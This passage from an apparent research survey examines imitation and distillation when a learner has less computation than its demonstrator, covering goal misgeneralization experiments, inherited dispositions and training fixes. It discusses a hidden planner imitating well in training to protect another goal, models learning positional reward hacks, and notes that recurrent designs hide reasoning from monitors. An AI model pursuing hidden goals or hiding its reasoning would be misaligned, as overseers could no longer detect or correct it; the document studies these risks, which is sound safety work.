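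Christiano thought that real systems would mix the two and that theory alone could not determine the proportions. He judged that in the language models of the time, planning mostly resulted from imitation. It was much easier to get a model to plan by having it imitate a person who was planning than by setting up a text that it could predict only by solving a hard problem.

A model that plans in order to predict could be dangerous if it treated control over the world as a way to predict better. Yudkowsky has argued that good prediction requires choices about what to attend to, and that these choices serve a goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner inside the network would have seen its choices affect only the network's own calculation. They argue that the simplest explanation of this is that the planner's influence ends when the network gives its output, so it would have no reason to consider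 acting on the outside world.

They give a related reply to the worry that a hidden planner could imitate well during training in order to protect another goal. Some other part of the network would have to compute what a person would do, and the planner would only approve the result. Training should replace the planner with a constant "yes", which would do the same job. They admit that the argument depends on the network's design, particularly on whether the planner and the imitator share weights.

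It is unclear whether limited computation makes a learner more or less likely to plan how to imitate. Planning takes computation beyond the imitation itself, and a learner that is already short of computation has little to spare. But such a learner also can't run a faithful copy of the person, and a compact planner that used general knowledge to work out what people tend to do might predict better than a crude copy.

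### What limited computation adds

Removing a planner's time limit shortens its description but lengthens its calculation. If a chess player has 30 legal moves at every turn, a simple search covers 900 lines at a depth of two moves and 810,000 at a depth of four. A network that has to answer in one pass cannot search without limit, so its lack of computation makes the outcome in Krueger's example less likely and favors a planner that looks less far ahead than the demonstrator.

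A planner that stops early still needs to score the positions it reaches. Suppose a learner that can look two moves ahead copies an engine that looks four moves ahead to find checkmates. Choosing moves by counting pieces after two moves would often match the engine's choices, so training might produce a planner whose goal is to win material. In an unfamiliar position, it would skillfully win a pawn and then get checkmated. A computation gap could create a misgeneralized goal in this way, though nobody has shown that it does.

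With still less computation, the learner cannot plan and has to rely on direct rules. These rules can be badly wrong, but they do not find new ways to reach a goal. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future moves, so one pass allows some planning. Wrong goals may therefore be most likely at intermediate gaps, where the learner can plan but not toward everything the demonstrator considered.

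A weak planner can also do some good with the wrong goal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent that maximizes an imperfect proxy does worse than one that ignores it, if the proxy carries too little information about what people want. It also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on the present situation if the agent's abilities are limited enough. But that proxy has to be well chosen, and training might find a different one.

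The danger could return if someone later gave the learner more computation. Sandmann and colleagues found that the full Leela engine, given enough search, overcomes its network's preference for safe moves, although the preference increases the computation needed. Search can do this because it evaluates moves by their predicted effect on the game's result. If the learner's scoring of outcomes were itself the proxy, more search would only make the learner better at pursuing the proxy.

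### Does a copy of a team keep its aims?

In iterated distillation and amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who works with many copies of an earlier model. Christiano hopes that each new model will be more capable and still share the person's aims. Yudkowsky doubts that either the teamwork or the imitation preserves those aims.

Yudkowsky objects to the teamwork because the assistants' good intentions can guide only work they understand. Suppose each assistant knows arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening and is then replaced. He asks how a team of such assistants could invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless its members mechanically carried out steps that none of them understood. Kind people who carry out a program's steps by hand do not make the program benign, because they cannot tell what it is for.

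Christiano agrees that a system of well-meaning parts can have bad aims. He thinks bad aims come from particular optimization pressures, so he plans to start with weak models that lack them, combine the models without adding any, and repeat. He sees the disagreement as one about how far people can break difficult thinking into simple parts, a question experiments could help settle.

The objection to copying is more directly relevant to the computation gap. Yudkowsky accepts that an exact copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and would accept a copy whose only difference was being slightly less intelligent. But an imitation that merely looks human to a human judge could have any fault that the judge cannot see. He compares it to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also makes the computer's memory send phone signals. Checking that the program solves the cube is much easier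 than checking that it does nothing else.

Exact imitation is also harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky argues that building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier than building one whose play scholars cannot tell from his. A model that could imitate people that well might already be dangerous.

Christiano wants a smarter overseer with access to the model's internal workings to check whether its actions have hidden purposes, and he wants methods for finding the situations in which the model would behave worst. With these checks, the imitations can make many mistakes, as long as being less capable doesn't give them different aims. A computation gap puts this condition at risk, and he regards both kinds of check as hard unsolved problems.

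Recent distillation experiments show that some dispositions survive copying. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios, one to accept harm to people to achieve an objective and the other to avoid it. Both then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions, and smaller models of other designs were trained on their correct answers. The table shows the share of test scenarios in which each model avoided harm.

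| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 56.3% | 31.4 points |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 points |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 points |

The students picked up most of the difference between their teachers, even though the training text did not discuss safety. Part of this difference came from the roughly 2% of tokens at which the two teachers would have continued differently. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss reduced the inherited difference by 29% for the Qwen student and 59% for the Granite student. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) likewise reports that three students took on their teachers' value preferences from data that contained no opinion questions.

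Copying can be uneven, however. Mistral teachers passed on their disposition more weakly, and the effect almost disappeared when Granite was the student. Neither family of teachers had a consistent effect on whether students complied with harmful requests. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found that hidden traits pass much more weakly between different models than between copies of the same one. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher produced stereotypes in response to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for ordinary instruction-tuned models. Toxicity rose only from 17.7% to 20.3%.

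These results support Christiano in one respect, since a student can inherit a disposition along with a skill, but a student could equally inherit a fault that nobody had noticed in the teacher. The results also cover only one round of copying, with students that could write out their reasoning much as their teachers did. They don't show whether a model that must answer immediately would keep the aims of a team that deliberated for days.

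### Misgeneralized goals in experiments

Goal misgeneralization itself is well established. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022) in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that the agent still avoided the obstacles on the way, so it had kept its skill. Another agent learned to collect keys that open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key.

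Language models make similar mistakes. Shah and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher examples in which it had to ask for unknown values before doing a calculation, and it then asked redundant questions when nothing was unknown. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct option in every training question was A, and the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness.

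A wrong goal can also be fairly consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes. They then gave the agents pairs of objects, many of which they had never seen, and recorded which one each agent reached first. Rankings of the objects, one per agent, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the pairs not used to make the rankings, although nothing in the training required such consistency. Shape usually mattered more than color, and goals learned early in training often persisted after the agents had learned new ones.

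None of these cases shows that a computation gap causes wrong goals. Running to a visible coin takes no more computation than running to the end of a level, and checking whether a value is unknown takes little. The agents of Langosco and colleagues and of Brown and Young learned from reward, so they had no demonstrator. The simplest explanation is ambiguous training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same behavior in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent with either one. The keys case comes closest to involving a computation gap, because working out how many keys are useful requires looking ahead and collecting every key doesn't. But nobody varied how much looking ahead the task required.

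### An experiment that would decide

No published experiment appears to test whether a weaker imitator of a planner acquires a different aim. The closest case is Leela's network, which learned to match a search and now tends to avoid sacrifices. The network has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles where the network found the right move and then dropped it, and in 97% of them this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. So the network chose safer moves over moves with a higher estimated chance of winning. That looks a little like a different aim, but a bias toward quiet moves would also explain it. Missing computation is not the obvious cause either, since the network had already found the right move.

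A better test could use the keys and chests. The demonstrator would be a planner that gets points only for opening chests, and experimenters would vary how many steps ahead it searches. Identical small networks would each learn to copy one version's moves, computing each move in a single forward pass. Deeper search might also change how often "fetch the nearest key" matches the demonstrator's move, so the experimenters should select training levels in which the match is, say, 90% at every depth. Otherwise, a stronger correlation between that rule and the demonstrator's moves could be mistaken for an effect of missing computation.

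The networks would then play levels with too many keys and with new walls. A low chest count could result from either a wrong goal or incompetence, so the networks would also be scored on a proxy goal, the number of keys they collect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) likewise adds a score for the proxy goal, which was never part of the policies' training. The new walls would show whether a network finds new routes to the keys or only repeats familiar moves. Choices between pairs of objects, as in Brown and Young's mazes, would test whether its preferences are consistent.

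Finally, some networks should get more layers or be allowed to write out their steps, while the training levels stay the same. The possible explanations predict different results from this change.

| Explanation | Keys collected in new levels | Effect of a deeper demonstrator | Effect of more computation for the learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost competence | Few | Fewer keys and chests | More chests |
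| Fixed habit | Many, until a wall blocks the usual route | Habit may grow stronger | Habit may weaken |
| Wrong goal from ambiguous data | Many, by new routes | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong goal from the computation gap | Many, by new routes | Stronger pursuit of keys | Weaker pursuit of keys |

The most informative planning depths to test would be just below and just above the learner's limit. In path-finding experiments by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, a small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four. If a network in the new test opened chests sensibly after copying a three-step planner but hunted for surplus keys after copying a four-step one, missing computation would be the likely cause. If it hunted for surplus keys in both cases, the ambiguity of the levels would be the better explanation.

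## Training methods that narrow the gap

Developers can change the situations a learner trains on, the demonstrator, the loss or the learner itself. Researchers designed most of these methods for cases where the demonstrator has information the learner can't see, and a method that works there may do little for a learner that lacks computation.

### Training on the learner's own situations

Behavior cloning trains the learner only on situations that the demonstrator reached. If the learner makes a mistake the demonstrator would not have made, it ends up in a situation it wasn't trained on and may not recover. A learner with a 1% chance of such a mistake at each step of a 100-step task spends an average of 37 steps off course if it never recovers, but only about two if it recovers within two steps.

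DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, supplies the missing examples in a loop:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.

With $h$ for a situation, $\pi^E$ for the expert and $\ell$ for the imitation loss, the policy after round $i$ is

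$$\pi_{i+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{j=0}^{i} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi_j}\big[\ell(\pi^E(h), \pi(h))\big]$$

On-policy distillation applies the same idea to language models. The student generates an answer, the teacher computes next-token probabilities at every point in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the teacher doesn't generate any text, it can process the whole answer in parallel, but developers have to run a second, usually larger model throughout training.

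Rohatgi and colleagues showed that copying errors need not build up with length if the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. That guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator as recorded, including its mistakes. Matching what the demonstrator would have achieved without mistakes is much harder. With recordings alone, the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the learner can query the same error-prone demonstrator about the learner's own attempts, the amount can grow only polynomially. For example, if the demonstrator errs at 10% of steps, only about one 100-step recording in 38,000 is free of errors, so the recordings hardly ever show how an error-free run ends. A learner that queries the demonstrator can ask about late situations it reaches itself.

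However, correcting drift does not give the learner the computation it lacks. DAgger converges to the best policy the learner can represent, which may still be poor. For example, the one-pass multiplication learner began its answer with "294" when the product begins with "298". In on-policy training, the teacher would show what should follow the mistaken "294". The teacher might stop and recalculate, but to know when to do the same, the learner would have to recognize that the 4 is wrong, which requires the multiplication it cannot do. It could learn to recalculate every time if it were allowed to write out the steps, but then the extra tokens would be closing the gap.

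Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether student models can learn to repair their own errors. They cut off attempts by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B just after a mistake, had a teacher with the solution write correct continuations, and trained the students on these. The students became better at predicting new corrections, but they recovered from errors less often than students trained by ordinary self-distillation. Training on corrections alone also lowered the average score on five sets of competition problems, by 7.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.4 for Qwen3-8B. The recovery test used at most 25 held-out questions per model, and the models already solved most of them before this training.

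### Keeping the demonstrator within reach

A demonstrator is easier to copy if it takes actions the learner could have chosen. Training a robot's teacher with extra motor noise had this effect, and Choudhury and Sodhi aim for the same effect with language-model agents in *Better Than Your Teacher* (2024). One of their tests is ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The teacher, GPT-4o, sees where every object is and which actions are best. It reads the student's failed attempts and rewrites the reasoning and action at steps that need correcting. Its instructions forbid it to reveal hidden facts, so it might tell the student to search the places where mugs usually are, without naming the right shelf. The student, Llama 3 8B, trains on the corrections and tries again, as in DAgger.

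Choudhury and Sodhi prove that after $N$ rounds at least one of the policies satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{T}J(\pi^E) - H(\pi^E)\big(\epsilon + \gamma(N)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps, $H$ measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake, $\gamma(N)$ reflects how well the updates have worked so far, and $\epsilon$ measures how far the expert's actions are from those of the best policy that lacks the hidden information. Giving the expert more information raises its reward but also raises $\epsilon$. In the experiment, the success rate was 73.1% when the expert used the least hidden information, 91% at an intermediate level and 5.2% when it used the most.

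The student's success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks rose from 65.7% to 91.8%, with a dip to 83.6% in the second round. It surpassed its teacher, GPT-4o, which scored 65.7% when it played without the hidden facts. The student also reached 82.1% in the first round when the teacher was Llama 3 8B with the hidden facts, so a stronger model was not essential.

The weakness is that developers enforce the constraint with a line in a prompt and have to guess how much the learner can use. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation, propose the rule that hidden information helps if the learner could reconstruct it when working on its own. They cite a comparison on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, in which students scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints about each step without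 the calculations. The rule is harder to apply to a computation gap, because whether the learner can reconstruct a solution depends on how much computation it can do.

### Choosing where to imitate

Developers can also leave the demonstrator alone and imitate it only where imitation works. ADVISOR, the method from Weihs and colleagues that solved the four-door puzzle, decides this separately for each state $s$. Its loss is

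$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_s\big[w(s)\,\mathrm{CE}(s) + (1 - w(s))\,L(s)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the imitation loss and $L$ is a reinforcement learning loss. To set the weight $w$, the network has a second output, the auxiliary actor, which learns purely by imitation and so shows how well the student's observations predict the teacher. The weight falls as the teacher and the auxiliary actor disagree:

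$$w(s) = \exp\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\text{teach}}(s) \,\|\, \pi^{\text{aux}}(s))\big)$$

If the teacher always takes a single action, the imitation weight is the auxiliary actor's probability for that action, raised to the power $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, the weight is 0.95 where the student can predict the teacher's action with 99% confidence. Where two actions are equally likely, the weight is 0.03, so the student learns almost entirely from reward.

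ADVISOR scored 0.80 out of 1 in the dark lava grid with the light switch, where every other method tested scored 0. In simulated homes, agents trained with ADVISOR reached a given location 88% of the time, compared with 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. When they had to find an object, they succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 14% for imitation and 32% for reinforcement learning.

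ADVISOR needs a reward, and the student must still discover by trial and error whatever the teacher never shows. Weihs and colleagues tested it mostly on navigation tasks, where the main obstacle was hidden information. In principle, it would also reduce the weight on imitation when the student lacks computation, because the auxiliary actor has the same limits as the student. In a chess position that needs a deep search, the auxiliary actor would predict the teacher's move poorly, so imitation would get little weight. Reward could not make the student search deeper, but it might teach the student to prefer positions it can handle.

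In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the worked solution. Hossain and colleagues tested where the student can follow the teacher by having Qwen3-1.7B finish interrupted attempts with different kinds of help.

| Extra help | Failed attempts, now correct | Correct attempts, still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 77% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 98% |
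| Solution to an unrelated problem | 32% | 91% |
| None | 37% | 95% |

The teacher's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from attempts that were going wrong. Of the attempts used in standard training, 72% never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit. Training thus concentrates on text where the teacher's guidance depends most on information the student doesn't have.

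Their alternative, OASIS, samples eight attempts at each problem, checks the final answers and trains only on the shortest correct attempt. The teacher still supplies the probabilities, but it receives another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, in place of the worked solution. The table gives the average gain in points over the untrained model on three sets of competition problems, with the reinforcement learning method GRPO for comparison.

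| Model | GRPO | Standard self-distillation | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.60 | 3.05 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 1.98 | 3.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.23 | 0.14 | 3.19 |

Hossain and colleagues think the standard method's gains shrink because larger students can recover from more errors unaided, which leaves the solution less to add. The trend is less certain than it looks in the table, because each figure comes from a single training run and the difference between the last two columns at 1.7 billion parameters is within the noise. The standard method also gained 2.2 points at 8 billion parameters when it trained on 12,800 problems instead of 3,200, so it can still help a large student.

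OASIS also generates many more tokens than the standard method, 43.5 million compared with 2.8 million at the smallest size. The student learns essentially nothing from a problem it fails eight times. OASIS avoids the gap by training on problems the student can already solve, so the student solves them more reliably but isn't shown how to solve problems that were out of reach.

### Removing the effect of having seen the answer

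Failed attempts could still be useful if the training target left out whatever the teacher merely copied. Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, estimate that part by running the model once more with the solution in view but without the problem. They then divide out this solution-only copy's predictions:

$$P(v) \propto P_0(v)\left(\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

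For each possible next token $v$, $P_0$ is the untrained model's probability given only the problem, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability given both problem and solution, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability given only the solution. A larger $\beta$ makes the correction more cautious. The following made-up example uses $\beta = 1$.

| Next token | Problem only | Problem and solution | Solution only | Purified target |
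|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 30% | 2% | 2% | 40% |
| The solution's next step | 20% | 90% | 80% | 30% |
| Any other step | 50% | 8% | 18% | 30% |

Standard training would push the probability of "wait" down to 2%. The purified target keeps "wait", because the teacher gave it a low probability only because of the solution. The method's drawback is that the right step gains only ten points. A solution often reveals what the problem was, so removing the copying also removes some useful guidance. In practice, a further function limits how much the correction can change any one token's probability, as Li, Xue and colleagues describe in their replication.

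Shen and colleagues found that the solution-only part of the teacher's update was larger than the whole update, because the rest partly canceled it. They also found that standard training does not always suppress expressions of doubt. Words expressing doubt became rarer on Qwen3-8B, but on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, uses of "wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 while other doubt words declined. Accuracy fell in both cases, so the number of doubt words alone is a poor measure of how carefully a model reasons.

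Qiu and Agarwal tested the correction independently. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with student and teacher both in reasoning mode. After 100 updates, the standard method had lowered the models' scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, while the purified method had raised them by 0.7 to 1.9 points. On OLMo-3-7B-Think, they changed only the target, not the loss. The model scored 58.5% with the purified target, 52.4% with the standard target and 55.8% with no training. The correction therefore improves the models, though much of its advantage over the standard method comes from avoiding the drop in scores which that method causes.

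Robert and Qader describe a related method that starts with the probabilities of a teacher given only the first half of the reasoning. It then moves them 60% of the way toward those of a teacher given all of it. This reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20%.

### Whether the solution makes a better guide

These corrections assume that the solution contributes something useful. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different problem and telling it that the example was not a hint. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores with its reasoning mode off. HMMT is a mathematics tournament run by Harvard and MIT students.

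| Benchmark | Untrained | Teacher saw the right solution | Teacher saw another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.5% | 45.0% | 55.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.0% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| HMMT 2025 | 11.8% | 16.2% | 25.6% |

The irrelevant solution worked better on every test. The kind of example still mattered, since physics solutions lowered accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly. A mathematical example probably leads the teacher to write in a way the student can use. This fits the recovery experiment, in which an unrelated solution did not help the model finish failed attempts. An example can improve the teacher's style without improving its ability to solve the problem. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) notes that other comparisons have also found gains without the solution to the problem at hand.

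Qiu and Agarwal traced much of the gain to the teacher's reasoning mode. Qwen3 can run with or without a dedicated reasoning block. The largest gains came when a teacher with reasoning on trained a student with reasoning off. In that setup, students learned more from a teacher that was not given the solution. After 100 updates, they scored 15.2 points higher than students whose teacher was given it at 4 billion parameters, and 8.6 points higher at 8 billion. When the teacher and student used the same mode, standard training gave no lasting gain.

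*Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also separates the two effects, by comparing the teacher's probabilities with and without the solution. If the student and teacher share a mode and a prompt, a teacher without the solution is the same as the student at the start of training, so the student has nothing to learn from it. The purified method's gains in that setting must therefore come from the solution, which shows that solutions have some value as guides.

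A teacher model that can see the solution gives surprisingly poor guidance, considering how well it solves the problem. Qwen3-8B solved 59% of the problems it had previously failed twelve times when it was shown the solution, and none without it. But when Qiu and Agarwal showed models partial attempts containing an error and asked whether everything so far was correct, models with the solution detected the error only 13% to 26% of the time. They could use the solution to solve the problem again without identifying what had gone wrong in the attempt.

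Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, offer an explanation that amounts to the teacher having too little computation to find errors. Finding an error requires comparing the attempt with the solution until the teacher finds where they differ. A teacher that only assigns probabilities gets one forward pass per token and never writes out that comparison. They measured how strongly the teacher's probabilities changed just after a known error, relative to error-free passages in the same attempt. When the teacher could see the solution, this relative change was close to zero for all three models they tested.

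They then had a model write a critique that quoted the faulty sentence and explained the mistake, and gave this critique to the teacher. At the errors, the teacher now assigned less probability to the student's faulty continuation. On logic puzzles, words such as "wait" or "actually" were the teacher's most probable next word at 24% of the tokens after an error, up from 5% when the teacher had only the solution.

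The quality of the critique limits how much it helps. GPT-5.2 located an error in 57% to 67% of the failed attempts. Qwen3-1.7B, critiquing its own work, did so in about 20%, and its critiques had a much weaker effect. A student that lacks the computation to find its mistakes may therefore still need a stronger critic. The evidence that critiques improve trained students is preliminary.

### Adding reward

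Reward can teach a learner to ask or check even if the demonstrator rarely needed to. Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, derive the best policy when training maximizes a reward $r$ and penalizes reverse divergence from the teacher with strength $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi^{\text{teach}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the earlier calculator example, the learner averages 0.5 points per sum unaided and 0.95 with the calculator. Suppose the teacher, who is good at sums, uses the calculator only 1% of the time, and treat the choice of whether to use it as a single action. With $\beta = 0.1$, reward multiplies the odds in favor of the calculator by $e^{4.5} = 90$, and the learner should use it 48% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, it should use it 99% of the time. If the teacher never uses the calculator, the formula gives it zero probability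 whatever the reward, so a learner anchored to its teacher in this way cannot acquire a habit the teacher lacks.

In practice, Yu, Liao and colleagues treat each response by the informed teacher as better than the student's own, without measuring the reward, and their training widens the difference between the two. They report higher average scores and steadier training than earlier self-distillation methods. But the teacher's response would count as better even if the teacher skipped checks because it had seen the answer, so the method has no direct way to reward checking. Doing so requires a reward for actual results, as in ADVISOR or GRPO, which is possible only when the results can be verified.

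In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) consider learners that never observe a reward. In their example, one door hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. An agent can listen for the tiger before choosing, for a penalty of 1. The expert already knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. Ignoring a small discount for delay, a learner that imitates the expert opens a random door and averages −45, while one that listens first earns 9 if its hearing is perfect.

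Their method first uses the demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over the rewards the expert may have been pursuing. The designers then add a prior, or starting estimate, for the penalty on exploratory actions that the expert never took. The agent then learns in a simulator the policy that does best on average given its uncertainty. In the tiger example, a rough estimate of the penalty is enough, because listening beats opening a random door whenever the penalty for listening is less than 55.

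The designers have to know that listening is an option and have a simulator that reproduces the hidden conditions at realistic frequencies. For a learner that lacks computation, extra thinking could replace listening, with a penalty for each token, though Vuorio and colleagues did not test this. Working out when more thinking is worth the penalty also takes computation, so a very limited learner might have to follow a fixed rule.

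### Giving the learner more computation

The most direct remedy for a computation gap is to let the learner use more computation. It can write out its steps, call the same calculator or code interpreter as the demonstrator, or look up results that developers computed in advance, like the memorized catalogs in the cryptarithm contest. Qiu and Agarwal's experiments show how much this can matter compared with a change in training. They trained students for about 16 passes on questions that the students had failed 16 times with reasoning mode off. After training, the students got 3% to 7% of their answers right with reasoning mode off and 62% to 78% with it on.

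Writing out intermediate steps takes time, so some researchers add computation inside the network instead. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs, each using a 12-layer student with about 0.4 billion parameters. A looped student runs all its layers several times before it outputs each token. A recurrent student makes one pass per token but feeds the final internal state from the previous token into the next pass, so steps can build on one another across tokens without being written out.

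Each student trained on ordinary text and on the probabilities of a larger teacher. The teachers had 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters, and the larger ones predicted text better. The table shows the students' results in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

| Student | No teacher | Best teacher | Largest teacher | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
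| Ordinary | 0.896 | 0.871 | 0.873 | 1.0× |
| Three loops | 0.879 | 0.851 | 0.852 | 2.9× |
| Four loops | 0.873 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 3.9× |
| Recurrent | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 1.1× |
| Recurrent, with an extra silent step per token | 0.865 | 0.836 | 0.836 | 2.3× |

Looping clearly helped, but the looped students still did slightly worse (by only 0.001 to 0.002 bits) with the largest teacher than with a medium-sized one. The recurrent students did not. Huang and colleagues say the trends do not establish statistically significant differences between designs. The improvement from extra computation is ten times as large as the looped students' drop and much safer to rely on.

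On mathematics problems, ordinary students gained little from larger teachers, looped students gained more, and recurrent students generally gained the most. The approach is also practical for models that developers already have. Huang and colleagues converted existing Qwen models to both designs during on-policy distillation, without repeating the models' original training, and the recurrent version scored highest with every teacher.

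Recurrence adds little computation when the model runs, but training takes longer because each example needs three passes to approximate the chain of internal states. Recurrence also makes written reasoning less useful for safety monitoring, since some steps no longer appear in the text.
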